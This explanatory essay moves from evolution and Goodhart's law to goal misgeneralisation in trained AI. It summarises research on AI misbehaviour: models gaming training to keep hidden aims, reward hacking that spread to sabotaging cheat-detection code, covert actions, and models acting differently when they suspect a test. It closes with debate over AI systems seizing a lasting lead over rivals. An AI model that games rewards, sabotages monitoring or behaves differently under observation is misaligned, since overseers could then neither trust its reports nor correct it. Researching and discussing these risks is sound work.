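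In another case, Charles Ofria wanted to stop the programs in Avida from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received them. Ofria made the inputs random, but then programs evolved that only sometimes did the tasks that sped up copying, so some passed the test by luck. He solved the problem by tracking how fast the programs copied themselves in the main environment.

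Sims's towers are an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when governments rely on them for control. People now usually state it more broadly and say that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Speed over a few seconds is a good sign that an ordinary animal can walk, because ordinary animals aren't built like towers, but selecting for speed made towers common and so made speed a worse sign of walking.

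A longer search can make this worse. Suppose one design in 10,000 is a tower that outscores every walker. If a programmer tests 100 designs and keeps the one with the highest score, there is about a 1% chance that the winner is a tower. With 50,000 designs, the chance is over 99%. The scoring rule is the same in both searches, but it is reliable only when the search is so small that it is unlikely to find a tower.

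Some measures remain useful despite Goodhart's law. The maize breeders in the last section selected for oil and got more of it because they measured what they wanted. The pencil factory's profit was a poorer measure because it left out the damage to the laundry.

### The peacock's tail

Animals also choose by stand-in measures. A peahen can't inspect a male's genes, so she judges him by his tail. The biologist Ronald Fisher suggested that such a preference begins when a trait is a sign of vigour, and that the preference itself can then exaggerate the trait far beyond the point where it helps the male survive.

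Suppose 80 out of every 100 plain peacocks live long enough to breed, compared with 60 out of every 100 with long tails. If peahens' preferences give each surviving long-tailed male three chicks and each plain survivor two, the long-tailed group has 180 chicks and the plain group 160. Long tails spread, even though they kill one in four of the males that would otherwise have lived to breed.

The preference can spread too. A female who chooses a long-tailed mate tends to have sons with long tails and daughters who inherit her preference, so the same birds come to carry the genes for both. When long-tailed sons attract more mates, they also pass on the genes for the preference, which makes even longer tails an advantage. Fisher called this a runaway process. It stops when the harm to survival cancels out the advantage in mating. A peahen who preferred plain males would have longer-lived sons,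 but those sons would struggle to find mates.

Biologists disagree about how much of the real peacock's tail this explains. A large tail may still be reliable evidence of health if weak males can't grow or carry one.

### Do the winners have to be maximisers?

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, disagrees with some people's view that the peacock's tail is a failure of evolution. Peahens are part of the environment that determines which peacocks succeed, so a species partly determines what counts as fit. He uses this to argue against the idea that competition must eventually leave only organisms that maximise fitness and firms that maximise money.

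Demski also argues that maximisers are hard to build. In textbooks, a firm sets its price where selling one more unit would add as much to its costs as to its revenue. Real firms mostly add a markup to their costs, partly because they don't know how demand would respond to a different price. Selection removes behaviour that does obvious harm, but it may leave a collection of habits that merely work well enough.

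Businesses can also survive without making much profit. Demski cites figures showing that the world's airlines made a total profit of $36 billion between 1945 and the end of the century, or 0.8% of their revenue. In the next ten years they lost $49 billion. Yet they carried passengers and paid their staff throughout.

Low profits are weak evidence about what firms are trying to do, because competition should keep profits low even if every firm maximises them. The airlines' losses are better evidence for Demski, since the industry lost more in a decade than it had made in half a century and still survived. But the losses show only that financial selection can be slow or weak, and the airlines may still have been trying hard to make money.

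Finally, he argues that successful organisms and firms create new ways to make a living. Trees support birds that nest in them and fungi that rot their wood. Some parasites need several host species to complete their life cycle, which no one would sensibly choose when designing a creature to reproduce as much as possible. Growing markets likewise support more kinds of business. Markets reward different things depending on what their customers want, and customers don't necessarily want money above everything else.

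This is a good reply to the claim that competition has a single inevitable winner. But it doesn't guarantee that any particular value will survive. A bakery whose owner cares about beautiful bread can survive if enough customers will pay for it, or if nobody nearby sells cheaper bread.

### Why animals don't pursue fitness

Another reason evolution doesn't produce fitness maximisers is that an animal can have descendants without wanting them. Hunger, lust and affection for the young were enough. The psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides described organisms as executing adaptations instead of maximising fitness. An *adaptation* is a feature that spread because it helped earlier generations reproduce, and the animal acts on it whether or not it still helps.

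In Western Australia, males of one jewel beetle species try to mate with discarded beer bottles. The bottles are brown and shiny with small bumps on the glass, much like a very large female. A beetle that was trying to have offspring would give up, but these beetles respond to colour and texture, which reliably identified females before people threw away bottles.

Humans understand reproduction far better than beetles do, but passing on their genes is still not their main aim. Contraception is the usual example. People want sex, and for most of history sex led to children often enough for the desire to spread. Now people can have sex without having children, and many do. If they wanted above all to pass on their genes, men would compete fiercely to donate sperm.

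Selection could hardly have built in a desire to spread one's genes directly. Our ancestors had no concept of a gene, and a meal's effect on how many grandchildren they had took decades to appear, while its effect on their hunger appeared within hours.

### Was fitness ever the target?

People usually take contraception to show that evolution optimised humans for fitness but produced creatures that want something else. Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI and psychology, objects that fitness was never a target, but a measure of how strongly selection acts on whatever traits are succeeding at the time, and those traits keep changing. For example, selection may favour bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote while neighbouring bacteria are vulnerable, then favour bacteria that save energy by making neither once the neighbours are resistant.

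*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports part of this. It examines four definitions of fitness and argues that under each one, fitness measures the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* compares natural selection to breeding cows. People say farmers breed cows for milk, not for fitness, even though the cows that give the most milk are the ones that reproduce. By the same standard, natural selection bred humans to find food and mates, make allies and avoid disease, and most people still want those things.

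Another objection is that humans may be an unusual product to judge evolution by. *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* points out that evolution also made bacteria and trees, which greatly outnumber us and don't use contraception. But we can learn little from bacteria and trees about what happens when selection produces something that can reason and plan, because humans are nearly the only example.

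Sotala is right that fitness is a poor name for a goal, but much of the argument doesn't depend on calling it one. A critic replied to him that the argument requires only drives whose results depend on circumstances. For most of history, nobody could try to eradicate a disease. Once people learned how diseases spread, old motives such as curiosity, compassion and fear of death led them to wipe out smallpox. This new behaviour didn't require a new drive to evolve.

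Sotala accepts this but draws a more hopeful conclusion. People from the distant past who heard about healers destroying a disease forever would understand the motive and probably cheer. A tribal warrior might despise office workers, but they all want respect and love. Drives can therefore lead to surprising actions and still be familiar to people who had them earlier.

### From evolution to trained AI

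In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues applied this kind of argument to artificial neural networks. Training adjusts a network's internal numbers, a little at a time, to improve its score. The score depends on what the network does, so training can't directly select what the network aims at. If training produces a system that plans and pursues an aim, that aim may merely have coincided with high scores during training. Such a system could behave well until circumstances change. A system that understood it was in training might even earn high scores to keep its aim. The Avida programs passed Ofria's test in a similar way, though they understood nothing.

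A trained agent can learn an aim that merely coincided with a high score in training. In a 2022 study, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on video game levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level. Running right and getting the coin had earned the same score in training, so the score gave no basis for favoring one over the other.

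Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied in 2023 that evolution is a poor analogy for AI training. Evolution changes genes, and genes don't contain a person's adult wishes or knowledge. They build a brain that learns for itself, and most of what it learns is lost when the person dies, unless others have picked it up. Training, by contrast, directly changes the network that people will use.

Pope also argued that contraception isn't an example of a mind trained in one world and then released into another, because people who use it grew up in a world that had it. Stone Age and modern people are more like two networks trained on different data, so it is no surprise that they behave differently.

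*The Standard Analogy* adds that natural selection gives very little feedback. The feedback is how many copies of a gene survive, and that number doesn't specify which behaviour would have been better. A developer can give a network billions of examples of the output she wants, which constrains the network's behaviour much more.

These differences weaken any forecast about AI that relies on evolution alone. The problem that Hubinger and colleagues described remains, because the video game agents had it too, and that evidence doesn't depend on biology. More feedback helps if it covers cases where two aims would lead to different actions, which even a billion levels with the coin on the right would not have done.

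Experiments with language models give some support to both sides. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the code in 12% of trials.

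They then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared. The tasks and the scoring were the same both times, so the score alone did not determine what else the model learned.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, is evidence that training can carry over to new situations as intended. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained models to reason about written rules against acting covertly. In a wide range of tests unlike the training, one model's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also said more often that they might be in a test, and this awareness reduced covert actions, so the improvement outside tests could be smaller.

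### Is the resulting aim arbitrary?

If training doesn't fully determine an AI system's aims, it matters which aims are likely. Some writers estimate this by counting possible aims. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* supposes that people will survive only if 100 bits of a powerful AI's goals are right, which is about one possibility in 10^30. He thinks making today's systems more humanlike might supply only a few of those bits.

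In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares counting arguments about AI to the claim that proteins can't have evolved because so few sequences work. Both treat the process as a random draw from an enormous space. Gyges accepts that an intelligent system could want almost anything, but argues that developers start from human writing and earlier systems they have studied, so the minds they can reach are a tiny and unusual subset of possible minds.

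Pope and Nora Belrose raised a similar objection in 2024. Far more networks fit their training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both. If counting were a reliable guide, trained networks would almost never work on new examples, but they often do.

The objection is correct about random draws, because the k/N argument covers only processes with no link to the goal, and training has such a link. But the more careful counting arguments count only the aims that would have earned the same scores in training, rather than assuming a draw from all possible minds.

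Even then, the chance of getting the intended aim depends on how likely training is to produce each aim, as well as on how many aims fit. Suppose 1,000 aims fit the training equally well and one is the intended one. If training is equally likely to produce any of them, the chance of getting the intended aim is 0.1%. If the intended aim is 5,000 times as likely as each of the others, perhaps because it is much simpler to represent, the chance is 5,000/5,999, or about 83%. We can't tell by counting which case is closer to the truth. The video game agents show that the favoured aim isn't always the intended one, but a more complete answer would need experiments on what kinds of aim training tends to produce.

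Competition between AI systems could also favour some aims over others. A 2026 essay, *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, accepts that an intelligent system need not share human morality, but argues against the idea that a system could keep improving itself and still care only about something like making as many paperclips as possible. "Paperclip" is a rough human category, so a system that came to understand the world in very different terms would have to keep translating its goal into those terms. The essay predicts that systems that have to do this would lose to rivals that value intelligence and keeping their options open as ends in themselves.

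The essay argues that simple drives broaden as intelligence grows, and its main example is human history. Our ancestors' urge to explore the next valley became a wish to map the universe, and their desire for status now produces abstract mathematics.

Critics replied that the essay attacks a claim few people make. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. It is a claim about which minds are possible, not that every goal is equally likely to win a competition. The advantage the essay claims for intelligence is also uncertain, since a system that wanted paperclips would have a strong reason to become more intelligent anyway. The essay concedes this, and its case then rests on the extra effort of translation, which nobody has measured.

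One reader pointed out that ants do extremely well with little intelligence, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few brilliant ones. The essay's author replied that ants aren't competing with humans for control of the future, and that humans could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

The essay also acknowledges that a system with a narrow goal could gain a large enough lead to shut out every rival before selection had time to act. It argues that such a lead is unlikely to last, because holding on to power would demand more and more intelligence. Still, it calls the possibility of a lasting lead the strongest objection to its view, and lists it among the findings that would count against that view. Even if the objection fails, competition will determine which aims win, and the essay does not claim that those aims will be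 good for people.
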